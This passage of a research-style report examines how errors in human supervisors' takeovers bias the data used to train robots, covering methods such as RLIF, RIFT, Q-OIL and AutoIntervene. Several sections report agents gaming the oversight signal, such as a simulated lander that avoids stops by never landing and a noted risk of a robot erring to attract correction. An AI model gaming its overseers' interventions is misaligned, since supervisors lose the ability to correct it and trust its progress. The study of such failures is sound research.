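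Time on watch can also produce this kind of bias. In an 18-minute experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* found that people became stricter and less sensitive as the task went on, though less so with regular feedback. If a supervisor's k rises from 1 to 1.6 during a shift, takeovers fall from 19% of steps to 8%. If the robot does its tasks in random order, this change averages out into one overall pair of error rates. But if it always packs boxes at the end of the shift, packing will look less than half as risky as it is.

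### How alarms make errors systematic

An alarm changes the supervisor's criterion from one step to the next. In the earlier example, this improves the labels on average, raising takeover precision from 22% to 41%. But the supervisor's remaining errors now tend to coincide with the alarm's errors. About three quarters of the needless takeovers follow a false alarm, and about three quarters of the hidden failures occur when the alarm stays silent.

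False alarms add only ordinary noise if they occur at random, but they usually have a specific cause. Suppose shiny trays confuse the robot's grip sensor and cause nearly all of the false alarms. The supervisor then takes over at 54% of the sound steps with a false alarm and at only 1.8% of the other sound steps. Because 54% is a majority, an agent that follows the more common label will learn that handling shiny trays is bad. The supervisor's takeovers pass the sensor's error on to the agent, even though the supervisor responded correctly given the alarm's overall accuracy.

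Keeping a record of the alarms is more useful than discarding every takeover that follows one, because it lets developers check whether takeovers at sound steps cluster around alarms. Discarding those takeovers would not solve the problem, and it would remove 95% of the justified ones. Of the takeovers that follow an alarm, 46% are justified, compared with 13% of those that follow silence. These figures come from the model and apply to a supervisor who shifts their criterion by the best amount. People usually shift it too little, so real takeovers may follow the alarm less closely.

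### Labels on the wrong step

A label can also correctly identify a failure but give the wrong time for it. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path and would hit a tree if its supervisor didn't step in at the last moment. The robot learns how to avoid the tree, but it may not learn to stay on the path. The longer the supervisor waits, the more steps might have caused the takeover, and some of those steps were safe. Unsafe steps in runs without a takeover get no label.

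The supervisor in the accumulation example, who allowed one needless takeover an hour, took 18 seconds on average to catch a failure. A robot that chooses ten actions a second would take 180 actions in that time. Marking only the last action as bad would leave the other 179 labeled acceptable, although the robot was already failing. Marking the last five seconds as bad would correctly label 50 of the 180, but it would also mislabel 50 sound actions as bad at each needless takeover.

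Reinforcement learning reduces the problem by assigning some of the blame to earlier actions, because it values an action partly by what tends to follow. An agent that learns only from the label on each separate action cannot do this. In the *Q-OIL* data, the last action before an intervention was typically no worse than the robot's other actions, so a "bad" label on it may provide very little information.

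### The outcome that a takeover prevents

Developers could avoid some of these problems by ignoring takeovers and training on what went wrong, but a takeover prevents the event that would have shown whether it was necessary. This is the selective labels problem, in which a person's decision determines whether anyone sees the true outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant returns without committing another offence only if it releases them.

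*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates a different quantity from the one its developers intended. For a supervised robot, it estimates how often a step ends badly when a supervisor has looked at it and let it continue. In the running example, that is 1% of steps, although the robot fails in 5%.

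The robot is equally reliable at both benches, but it looks 11 times worse at the walkway if judged by takeovers and 11 times worse in the quiet corner if judged by failures the supervisor didn't stop. Both differences come entirely from the supervisor.

The outcome after a takeover doesn't show whether the robot would have succeeded on its own. If the operator takes control and picks up the part, the log records a success in either case. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) criticises predictive methods for treating decisions and outcomes as independent when the decision can change the outcome.

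The log alone may therefore give only a range of possible hit rates and failure rates. Suppose every missed failure causes visible damage, so the developers know about all 8, but they can't tell which of the 193 takeovers were needed. If none were needed, the hit rate was 0% and the robot failed in 0.8% of decisions. If all were needed, the hit rate was 96% and the robot failed in 20% of decisions.

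Narrowing the range requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers when judges and other decision-makers may see information that isn't in the record. It obtains exact answers by assuming that missing outcomes resemble observed ones once the recorded information is taken into account, and that no kind of case always gets the same decision. Supervision can violate both assumptions. An operator may hear a motor straining when the log contains only video, and if every operator stops the robot whenever a hand is near the blade, the log contains no outcomes for that situation.

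Medical researchers face a related problem called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* describes it for prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only people with a positive test get the definitive examination, the test appears to miss fewer cases and give more false positives than it actually does.

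Developers create the same bias when they review mainly takeovers. Suppose reviewers use written rules to judge recordings of all 193 takeovers but only a tenth of the 807 other steps. They can expect to find 42 failures among the takeovers and about one among the other steps they review. If they calculate the rates directly from the reviewed cases, they get the following.

| | True value | From the reviewed cases |
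|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 98% |
| Needless-takeover rate | 16% | 65% |
| d' | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| c | 0.0 | −1.2 |

The supervisor's criterion is neutral, but they appear to take over at the slightest sign of trouble. Counting each reviewed non-takeover ten times would correct the average. However, a sample of 81 steps could easily contain no missed failures or two, and each one would change the estimate greatly.

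Simulation is another way to recover the missing outcome. Waymo (2020), the self-driving car company, described how it simulates the seconds after a test driver takes control to estimate what would have happened if the car had continued. The simulation starts from the real positions and movements of everyone on the road, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene. But whether a simulated collision occurs depends on how people would have reacted to the car, as Waymo (2020) notes in a companion paper on its safety methods. The simulated outcome is therefore another label with errors, probably more on crowded streets than on empty ones. These errors will also be systematic, but they don't depend on how nervous the test driver was.

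### Pooled supervisors and an improving robot

Most training logs combine the work of several people. Suppose two supervisors each have d' = 2 and handle the same number of decisions, but one always uses k = 0 and the other always uses k = 2.

| | Lenient supervisor | Strict supervisor | Combined log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 1,000 decisions | 524 | 47 | 285 |
| Takeover precision | 9% | 54% | 13% |
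| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The lenient supervisor contributes 92% of the takeovers, so the agent learns what counts as bad behaviour almost entirely from one person. In the combined log, the pair also look less able than either supervisor is, because some of the variation in takeovers comes from who was on duty.

If the developers assign shifts at random, differences between supervisors add noise to the data. But if the strict supervisor always works nights, the robot's behavior at night will look safer. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) includes a variable for who made each decision and allows for information that the decision-makers saw but the dataset lacks. Takeover logs need to record at least the supervisor's identity, because without it nobody can tell whether takeovers are due to a nervous supervisor or a bad robot.

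A single supervisor's labels also change meaning as the robot improves. When the failure rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and the supervisor raises the criterion k from 1 to 2.17, the chance of a takeover at a sound step drops from 16% to 1.5%. Suppose the robot gripped parts from the left early on and later switched to gripping them from the right, and both grips are equally good. In the combined log, sound grips from the left lead to takeovers almost 11 times as often. The agent will learn to avoid gripping from the left only because the robot did so when the supervisor was quicker to take over.

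The supervisor may also respond to how the robot used to behave. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, people decide whether to intervene before they see the robot's next action, based on what they expect it to do. If the robot has improved since they formed those expectations, they may take over when it was about to act correctly. That would bias the labels the other way, with too many takeovers.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek assume that supervisors step in more slowly as their trust grows. In their method, a takeover happens when the total error over a recent window exceeds a threshold, which they raise as the robot improves. This schedule is an assumption, but they also saw natural delays when people supervised the robot. Sometimes the person didn't react in time, and sometimes they noticed a mistake developing but waited to see whether the robot would recover.

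Their model also shows which labels remain comparable when the threshold changes. If a late takeover means that the errors exceeded a trusting supervisor's high threshold, and early restraint means that they stayed below a wary supervisor's low one, then the late behaviour was worse. An early takeover and late restraint can't be ranked this way, because errors above the low threshold may be smaller or larger than errors below the high one. An improving robot's log consists largely of pairs that can't be ranked, since most takeovers come early and supervisors rarely step in later.

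## What noisy intervention data does to the agents trained on it

The damage labelling errors do depends on what the agent learns from a takeover. Some agents copy what the supervisor did after taking control, while others treat takeovers as a penalty and learn to avoid them.

### Copying corrections and avoiding penalties

HG-DAgger ("human-gated DAgger") is a standard method for copying. The supervisor takes control whenever they see fit, and the agent learns to imitate their actions in similar situations. RLIF, which gives the last action before a takeover a reward of −1, is the best-known example of learning from penalties. HIL-SERL falls between the two. *UniIntervene++* describes it as storing corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience for reinforcement learning.

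| | Needless takeover | Missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that copies corrections | Adds a human action where the robot needed no help, which does harm if the action is worse than the robot's own | Leaves the agent without an example of how to recover |
| Agent that avoids penalties | Penalises a sound action, and loses the rest of the run if the takeover ends it | Weakens the penalty for a mistake, though other takeovers may still supply it |

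If the supervisor is skilled, missed failures should harm an agent that copies the supervisor more than needless takeovers do. In the running example, 151 of the 193 corrections begin when the robot is working properly, and the agent mostly learns from these another way to do something it could already do. It learns nothing about recovering from the 8 missed failures. For an agent that avoids penalties, needless takeovers are the bigger problem because they account for nearly four fifths of the penalties.

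Copying also wastes some information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* points out that HG-DAgger uses the supervisor's actions but ignores what their decision to step in implies about the robot's behaviour. An agent trained this way can learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them.

### The expected penalty

Suppose the supervisor takes over at a share H of failing steps and a share F of sound ones, whatever the robot is doing. A takeover gives a reward of −1 and anything else gives 0. The expected reward is then −H at a failing step and −F at a sound one, which we can write as

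expected reward = −(F + (H − F) × [failure])

where [failure] is 1 if the robot is failing and 0 if it is not. Over an episode (one attempt at the task) with T steps, n of them failures, the rewards add up to

expected total = −(F × T + (H − F) × n)

If all episodes have the same length, F × T is the same for every behaviour, so the behaviour with the fewest failures has the highest expected total as long as H is greater than F. Luo and colleagues rely on the same condition in their analysis of RLIF. Their supervisor is equally accurate on failing and sound steps, so they only have to assume that it is right more than half the time.

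Errors at a constant rate therefore shrink the signal without changing the order of behaviours. In the running example, the gap in average penalty between a sound step and a failing one is 0.68 instead of 1. Telling a behaviour that fails in 5% of steps from one that fails in 10% takes about five times as much data as with a perfect supervisor. If the supervisor has a stricter criterion for intervening (k = 2), the gap is only 0.48, but the comparison takes 3.5 times as much data as with a perfect supervisor, because so few penalties fall on sound steps.

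The result no longer holds when episodes differ in length, because the agent loses F for every step. Suppose a careful robot needs 60 steps and never fails, while a hasty one needs 20 steps and fails in 5 of them. A perfect supervisor would give them totals of 0 and −5. The supervisor in the running example would give the careful robot −9.5 and the hasty one −6.6, so the agent would learn to be hasty.

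Developers who know H and F can correct for this by replacing each reward with

(reward + F) / (H − F)

In the running example, a takeover then counts as −1.23 and a step without one as +0.23. Failing steps average −1 and sound steps average 0, so length no longer matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) builds such corrected rewards from known error rates, using the approach Natarajan and colleagues developed for labels. The corrected rewards are right on average but vary more than accurate ones, so the agent still needs extra data.

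A single correction can't help if F varies by situation, as it does for the supervisor who is nervous beside the walkway. An agent that can choose where to work will still learn to avoid the bench there. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the general point that distorted rewards can change which policy is best.

### When a takeover ends the episode

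In the cases so far, the robot continues after each takeover. A stop button usually ends the episode, so the agent can receive at most one penalty per episode, no matter how many times it would have failed.

A robot that never fails has only a 3% chance of finishing a 20-step job without a needless stop by the supervisor in the running example.

| | Robot never fails | Robot fails at every step |
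|---|---|---|
| Expected total if the job continues after each takeover | −3.2 | −16.8 |
| Expected total if the first takeover ends it | −0.97 | −1.00 |

The better robot still has the higher total, but the difference has almost disappeared. (Most methods also give later rewards less weight, which would restore some of it.)

The result also depends on how the learning algorithm treats the end of an episode. *Gymnasium* (2024), a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination from truncation. Termination means the task is over and there is nothing more to gain or lose. Truncation means something outside the task, such as a time limit, cut the episode off, so the algorithm estimates what the agent would have earned by continuing. For example, a racing car that is about to crash just past the finish line loses nothing if the finish counts as termination,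 but has a reason to drive more safely if it counts as truncation.

If a stop counts as termination, adding the same constant to every reward can change what the agent learns. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a three-state task in which the agent can continue or end the episode. If every reward is +1, it should continue as long as possible, and if every reward is −1, it should stop at once. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both effects in practice. Agents with positive rewards ran until the time limit without completing the task, while agents with negative rewards sometimes ended episodes early by failing. In their proofs, Luo and colleagues give a reward of 1 for each step without a takeover, instead of −1 for each takeover. They note that the two differ only by a constant. The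 difference is harmless in their analysis because episodes there never end.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* tested the effect of termination by removing the penalty for takeovers while still treating each stop as termination. The agent still learned to avoid stops, because it lost all the reward it could have earned after each one, and its success rate collapsed. The paper therefore recommends treating stops as truncation, which keeps the penalty for a stop separate from the value of what would have followed.

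Truncation doesn't recover the experience the agent lost. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) shows a related effect in language-model agents that gather information over several turns. In the experiment, complete runs lasted up to ten turns, and a random selection was cut off at the third. As more runs were cut short, the early exploratory steps received less credit, because their benefits often appear only later.

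### Informed and random takeovers

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF in 2023 on three simulated tasks: turning a pen in a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. Their informed supervisor is the simulated one described earlier, which takes over at 95% of the steps where it should and 5% of the others (d' = 3.3, with a neutral criterion). They compared it with a supervisor that takes over at random times, for which H = F and d' = 0. They also varied how well the supervisor could do the task itself.

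The pen scores are success rates. On the other tasks, a reference expert scores 100. In HG-DAgger, the informed supervisor took over when its action differed enough from the agent's, and the random supervisor controlled the robot for 85% of steps.

| Task and supervisor's own skill | RLIF, informed | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, informed | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 74 |
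| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |
| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 87 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 24 |

RLIF did well even when the supervisor was bad at the task, as long as they knew when to step in. HG-DAgger depended much more on the supervisor's skill. With the most skilled supervisors, HG-DAgger did at least as well with random takeovers as with informed ones. This fits the idea that needless takeovers do little harm when the corrections are good. Random takeovers also gave HG-DAgger many more actions to copy.

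When takeovers are random, the expected penalty is the same at every step, yet RLIF could still learn from them. The supervisor's own actions entered the data without a penalty, and the agents started with some expert demonstrations, both of which could have guided them towards good behaviour. Some of the results with random takeovers were also very uncertain, including the hopper's score of 75, which had a margin of 29 points either way.

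Luo and colleagues also made the supervisor's judgement worse. When the least skilled supervisor in the walking task judged actions by the best available estimate of their value, the agent scored 103. It scored 67 with a medium-quality estimate and 34 with a poor one. Using a poor estimate is closer to a real loss of sensitivity than making random errors is, because a poor estimate will tend to misjudge the same situations each time.

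A human operator then supervised a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes, with 100% success, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success, over 20 trials each. So human takeovers can be informative enough for RLIF, at least on short tasks. The experiment did not measure the operator's H and F, so it doesn't show how many errors RLIF tolerated.

### Needless stops and missed failures

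*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, published in February 2026, introduces RIFT, a method that starts from a policy the agent has already learned, for example by imitating demonstrations. Like RLIF, RIFT penalises takeovers, but it also penalises the agent for moving away from this prior policy.

The main experiments used a simulated lunar lander and a simulated supervisor who could only press a stop button. The supervisor pressed it whenever the lander's action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The researchers then added needless stops or missed failures. The table shows the resulting success rates.

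| Probability of error | RIFT, needless stops | RLIF, needless stops | RIFT, missed failures | RLIF, missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 98% | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
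| 99% | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Missed failures hardly affected RIFT, even when the supervisor overlooked 99% of them. Needless stops did more damage, and at a 99% rate of needless stops RIFT was no better than RLIF. RLIF's results vary a lot between training runs, with margins of error of around 0.2, so little can be concluded from its rises and falls. Unlike the original, this version of RLIF also had no human corrections to learn from.

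The two errors differ because of what each does to the data. A missed failure only weakens the penalty. If the supervisor misses 99% of failing steps, the average penalty for a failing step falls from 1 to 0.01, but it still steers the agent away from failure because sound steps receive no penalty. A needless stop also prevents the agent from seeing the rest of the flight, including the landing. If 99% of good flights are stopped needlessly, only 1% reach the landing.

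However, the percentages in the table are not comparable, because those for missed failures are probabilities per step and those for needless stops are probabilities per flight. If a landing takes 250 steps, a 90% chance of a needless stop during the flight means an F of 0.9% per step, and a 99% chance means 1.8%. RLIF's simulated supervisor, with an F of 5%, would stop almost every flight of that length before it finished. The results therefore show that RIFT tolerates a small F, but not that it tolerates a supervisor who interrupts 90% of sound steps.

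The results for missed failures also depend on the errors being independent from one step to the next. A supervisor who misses 99% of failing steps has a 63% chance of stopping a failure that lasts 100 steps, because each step is another chance to notice it. But a person who hasn't noticed that the lander is tilting will probably not notice a moment later either. If each lapse lasted for the whole failure, the supervisor would stop only 1% of failures. And if they never recognised a certain kind of failure, the agent would receive no penalty for it.

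The researchers varied one type of error at a time and used simulation instead of human supervisors, arguing that this gave them the control they needed to test their theory. Real supervisors make both types of error, and both tend to cluster in particular situations.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the job

RLIF succeeded only 66% of the time even when the supervisor made no errors, because an agent can avoid takeovers without completing the task. In another version of the experiment, the supervisor stopped the lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. RIFT, given the same stops, learned to land.

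Better detection wouldn't solve this problem. Even a supervisor with perfect sensitivity would leave a hovering lander alone, because hovering isn't failure by the supervisor's standard. The researchers call a supervisor's takeovers informative if every behaviour that avoids them also does the task well. When takeovers are less informative, the agent needs another basis for choosing between the behaviours that avoid them, and RIFT uses the prior policy. The researchers prove that no rule for making this choice is right for every task.

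RIFT therefore needs a prior policy that contains useful information about the task. In a test of this, RIFT started from a prior policy that had learned only from the same takeover penalties. That policy already succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT barely improved it.

Another supervisor stopped the lander at speeds a skilled pilot would normally use. These needless takeovers were systematic, since they always interrupted the same sound behaviour. RIFT learned to land more slowly, sometimes circling back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done. So when supervisors are nervous about one way of doing a task, an agent may find another that they accept. The change did little harm here because a slow landing still counts as a success.

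### How good real corrections are

Agents that copy a supervisor's corrections rely on the supervisor to act well after taking over. *Q-OIL* measured how well the eight people who supervised a simulated robot did this, using about 40,000 steps under human control. It used a learned reference policy to estimate how many steps the robot needed to reach its goal.

After an average corrective action, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action. The ratio was 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations, so people chose worse actions when they took over than when they did the whole task themselves. In 83% of takeovers the robot progressed more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it ended up further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

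These figures may be somewhat harsh, because the reference policy is a learned program and may undervalue approaches it never learned to use. In the study, people and the trained robot sometimes preferred different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. Taking over is also harder than starting from scratch because the robot is often already in an awkward position.

Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, treats human takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) rejects interactive imitation for ordinary cars because it works well only when interventions are consistent, and average drivers may not intervene consistently.

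The Q-OIL method gives human corrections a small bonus during reinforcement learning, alongside a reward for completing the task. The bonus encourages the robot to try what the human did, while the task reward can show that it was a bad idea. A separate estimate of value keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover. Otherwise the robot could learn to make mistakes in order to be corrected. The researchers expect the bonus to fade as the robot improves and takeovers become rare. If the supervisor keeps making needless takeovers, the bonus would not fade completely, because the takeover rate could never fall below F.

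In tests on real robots supervised by one person, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the methods it was compared with. These tests don't show how well it handles detection errors, because the researchers did not vary those errors.

### The ranking of methods depends on the supervisor

Because human experiments are slow, researchers often use simulated supervisors to choose between learning methods. Q-OIL tested whether this leads to the right choice. Four people supervised the training of six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL then repeated the training with three simulated supervisors: one that took over when progress stalled, one that responded to individual poor actions, like the simulated supervisor in RLIF, and one that took over at random.

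The ranking of the methods depended on the supervisor. HG-DAgger looked better with the supervisor that reacted to single actions, and HIL-SERL with random takeovers. Only the supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as the human participants.

A random ordering of six methods has a 1 in 720 chance of matching the human one, but the match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn much from the human supervisors in the time available, so their order may be largely accidental. Two of the six methods were also versions of Q-OIL. The finding that rankings change is better supported than the claim that one simulated supervisor ranks the methods correctly.

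It also casts doubt on results from simulated supervisors that react very accurately to single actions. In the Q-OIL study, poor single actions had little to do with when people took over, so a method that blames the last action before a takeover will get much less information from human takeovers than from those of RLIF's simulated supervisor.

### Late takeovers

A robot that is corrected late may learn to avoid a tree but not to stay on the path. Zhu, Meger and Dudek measured how much late corrections harm an agent that learns by imitation. They used HG-DAgger to train agents to control a simulated humanoid, with equal amounts of data from supervisors who stepped in early and supervisors who stepped in late.

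| Delay before takeover | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

With the longest delays, the humanoid's runs also ended early about three times as often as with the shortest.

They also tested several methods on simulated driving with human supervisors. On a motorway, HG-DAgger crashed or left the road in 85% of runs. EIL, which also learns from the absence of takeovers, did so in every run. It treats states that didn't lead to a takeover as good, so when supervisors react late or miss a failure, it learns that dangerous driving is acceptable.

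The paper's own method asks supervisors to rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, and uses the ratings to work out which stretches of driving were worse than others. Agents trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of motorway runs. Part of the advantage came from additional unsupervised runs, without which the figure rose to 50%. With less accurate ratings, it was 58%. The improvement over HG-DAgger was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and smaller still at a junction (40% against 45%).

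In the lunar-lander experiments, delay hurt one penalty method, RLIF, far more than the other, RIFT. RIFT succeeded at least 99% of the time even when each stop came 64 steps late, while RLIF's success rate fell from 62% with no delay to about 1% at 32 steps. Reinforcement learning can attribute a stop partly to earlier actions, but RLIF's collapse suggests that this is not enough when delays are long. RIFT's prior policy probably helped by keeping the lander close to sensible behaviour while the agent learned what had caused the stops. The simulated delay was the same for every stop, whereas a person's delays vary.

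### Letting a machine decide when control changes hands

Another way to reduce the supervisor's detection errors is to let a program decide when to call them in. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) tested this on a two-armed robot that learned by copying corrections. The program compares the camera images and the robot's planned movements with a record of successful runs. It transfers control to the supervisor if the match is poor twice in a row, and returns control to the robot when its plans match successful runs again.

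The program uses separate thresholds for calling the operator and for returning control, both based on successful demonstrations that the robot did not train on. The thresholds for calling the operator would reject only the worst 5% of those demonstrations' values on each score. The thresholds for returning control are stricter and would reject the worst 30%, which stops control from switching back and forth.

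Tang and Zhi compared the program with an operator who decided when to take over and when to hand back. Each method had two rounds of training on seven tasks, such as folding towels and packing boxes, with 25 test runs per task.

| Training | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465 s |
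| Manual switching | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Automatic switching | 80.0% | 123 s |

Tang and Zhi think that manual switching did worse partly because operators kept control for too long. The extra actions came from situations the robot could already handle, so the useful corrections made up a smaller share of the data. Keeping control too long is a mild form of needless takeover, since the operator was right to step in. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the program controlled both the start and the end of each takeover. Automatic switching gave better results on five of the seven tasks and slightly worse ones on the other two, so its average advantage may depend on the choice of tasks.

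In a separate test, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 cm in ten runs and left it alone in ten others. The program called the operator after every failed grasp and never interrupted a normal run. This gives a d' of about 3.4 with the log-linear correction, the highest value possible with so few runs. Two earlier automatic switches interrupted 80% and 90% of the normal runs.

A program's errors can still be systematic. When Tang and Zhi turned off the part that tracks progress through the task and lowered the object the robot had to grasp, the program detected only 30% of the failures. The robot kept reaching for the object and missing, but its camera images and planned movements still looked like those of a successful run. The program did not call in the operator, so the log contained no corrections for this repeated failure.

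## Recovering sensitivity and criterion from intervention records

If nobody has labelled the failures, a log of takeovers gives one number about the supervisor, the takeover rate q. Three unknown quantities produce it:

q = pH + (1 − p)F

where p is the failure rate, H the hit rate and F the needless-takeover rate. In the running example q is 19.3%, but any of these four supervisors would produce the same figure.

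| Failure rate | H | F | d' | k | Takeover precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 87% | 19% | 2.0 | 0.88 | 2% |
| 20% | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 1.49 | 72% |
| 5% | 19% | 19% | 0 | 0.87 | 5% |

The last supervisor can't recognise failures at all. A longer log would give a more precise estimate of the 19.3% but wouldn't rule out any of the four. Statisticians call it an identification problem when several explanations predict the same data, however much of it is collected. To tell the explanations apart, developers need another kind of information or an assumption in its place.

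### What a criterion reveals about costs

Even an exact measurement of the supervisor's criterion doesn't show how much the supervisor cares about each error. The best beta is the odds that the automation is sound, multiplied by the weight of a needless takeover relative to a missed failure. Different combinations of the two can give the same product. For example, a beta of 1 is best when the automation is as likely to be sound as to have failed and both errors matter equally. It is also best when the odds are 9 to 1 that the automation is sound and a missed failure matters nine times as much as a needless takeover.

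| Failure rate the supervisor believes | Cost of a missed failure, in needless takeovers |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

A supervisor with a beta of 1 may therefore expect failures to be rare but care a great deal about catching them, or may regard the two errors as equally bad and expect the robot to fail half the time. We can infer what supervisors value from their criterion only if we know how often they expect the robot to fail.

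A supervisor who underestimates how often a robot fails can seem less concerned about missed failures than they are. If a supervisor thinks a missed failure is 19 times as bad as a needless takeover but believes the robot fails in only 0.5% of decisions, their best beta is 10.5. A manager who knows that the true rate is 5%, and assumes the supervisor knows it too, would infer from that beta that the supervisor considers a missed failure only 1.8 times as bad.

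People usually shift their criterion less than the payoffs warrant, which also distorts the inference. In the baggage-search experiment by Lacson and colleagues, one group faced payoffs that made missing a target 16 times as bad as a needless search. Working backwards from that group's criterion gives a ratio of only 1.4.

### Planted failures

The most direct way to measure H is to deliberately create failures and count how many the supervisor catches. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

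In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The threats appeared in 2.9% of bags and varied widely in difficulty, so a screener's hit rate depended partly on luck. At first, about 100 planted threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, the same reliability required 189, probably because hit rates had risen so high that screeners' scores differed little. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 planted threats per screener, more than any screener saw in six months.

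The airport also ran covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in these tests, and an increase of one standard deviation in the planted hit rate raised the odds of finding a real item by nearly half. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted ones. A developer who plants failures to test supervisors should likewise trust the resulting ranking of supervisors more than their hit rates.

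Some planted threats are easier to find because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search images based on 600 planted threats. Items that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to spot. About one image in six had this flaw, but removing it would have raised the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so it probably explains little of the gap between planted and real threats. The mix of easy and hard items may matter more. In the airport's covert tests, the odds of finding an item were about one-eighth as high in the most complex tests as in the simplest.

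Planted failures measure H but not F. The airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of the rejected bags contained forbidden liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. Buser and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate sensitivity or bias. However, if a supervisor does better than chance, F can't exceed the ordinary takeover rate, q. In the running example, a planted hit rate of 84% and a takeover rate of 19.3% imply that d' is at least 1.87. The true value is 2, and this lower limit gets closer to it as real failures become rarer.

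Measuring F directly also requires planted sound cases, such as recordings of successful runs that the supervisor believes are live. In their test of people who check AI-assisted work, Peh and colleagues similarly put true but surprising statements beside the planted errors, so that a candidate who changes everything suspicious loses credit. They first told the AI to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the planted error. Code now inserts the errors after the AI has written its draft. In simulations, the AI corrected every planted error in all 15 runs when it received both the draft and its source. If candidates can paste both into an AI, the hit rate may therefore measure the AI's ability rather than theirs.

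Planting failures also makes failures more common, which can change the criterion the researcher wants to measure. Suppose the robot fails in 0.5% of decisions and the developers plant failures in another 2.9%. For a supervisor with d' = 2, the best k then falls from 2.17 to 1.20, and adopting it raises the hit rate from 43% to 79%. The 79% is an accurate estimate of the hit rate while the planting continues, but it will be far too high if the planting stops. Airports partly want this effect, since they also plant threats to keep screeners alert. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them nothing was planted.

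### Correcting the takeover rate

A developer who has estimated H and F can recover the failure rate from the log. Rearranging the formula for q gives

p = (q − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the running example it gives (19.3 − 15.9) / (84.1 − 15.9), which is 5%.

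When failures are rare, a small error in F can change the corrected failure rate a lot, because most takeovers are then needless and the result depends on a small difference between q and F. If the developer estimates F at 14% instead of 15.9%, the formula gives a failure rate of 7.5%. An estimate of 19.3% gives zero, and anything higher gives a negative rate. Errors in H matter much less. If H is estimated at 74% instead of 84%, the formula gives 5.9%.

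An error in F changes the estimated failure rate by about (1 − p) / (H − F) times as much, which is 1.4 times in this example. To estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, a developer would need to observe the supervisor's responses to about 10,000 decisions known to be sound. With only 100, the margin would be about 10 points, which is useless for a rate of 5%. Planting only failures therefore provides an estimate of H but not of F, which is the more important of the two.

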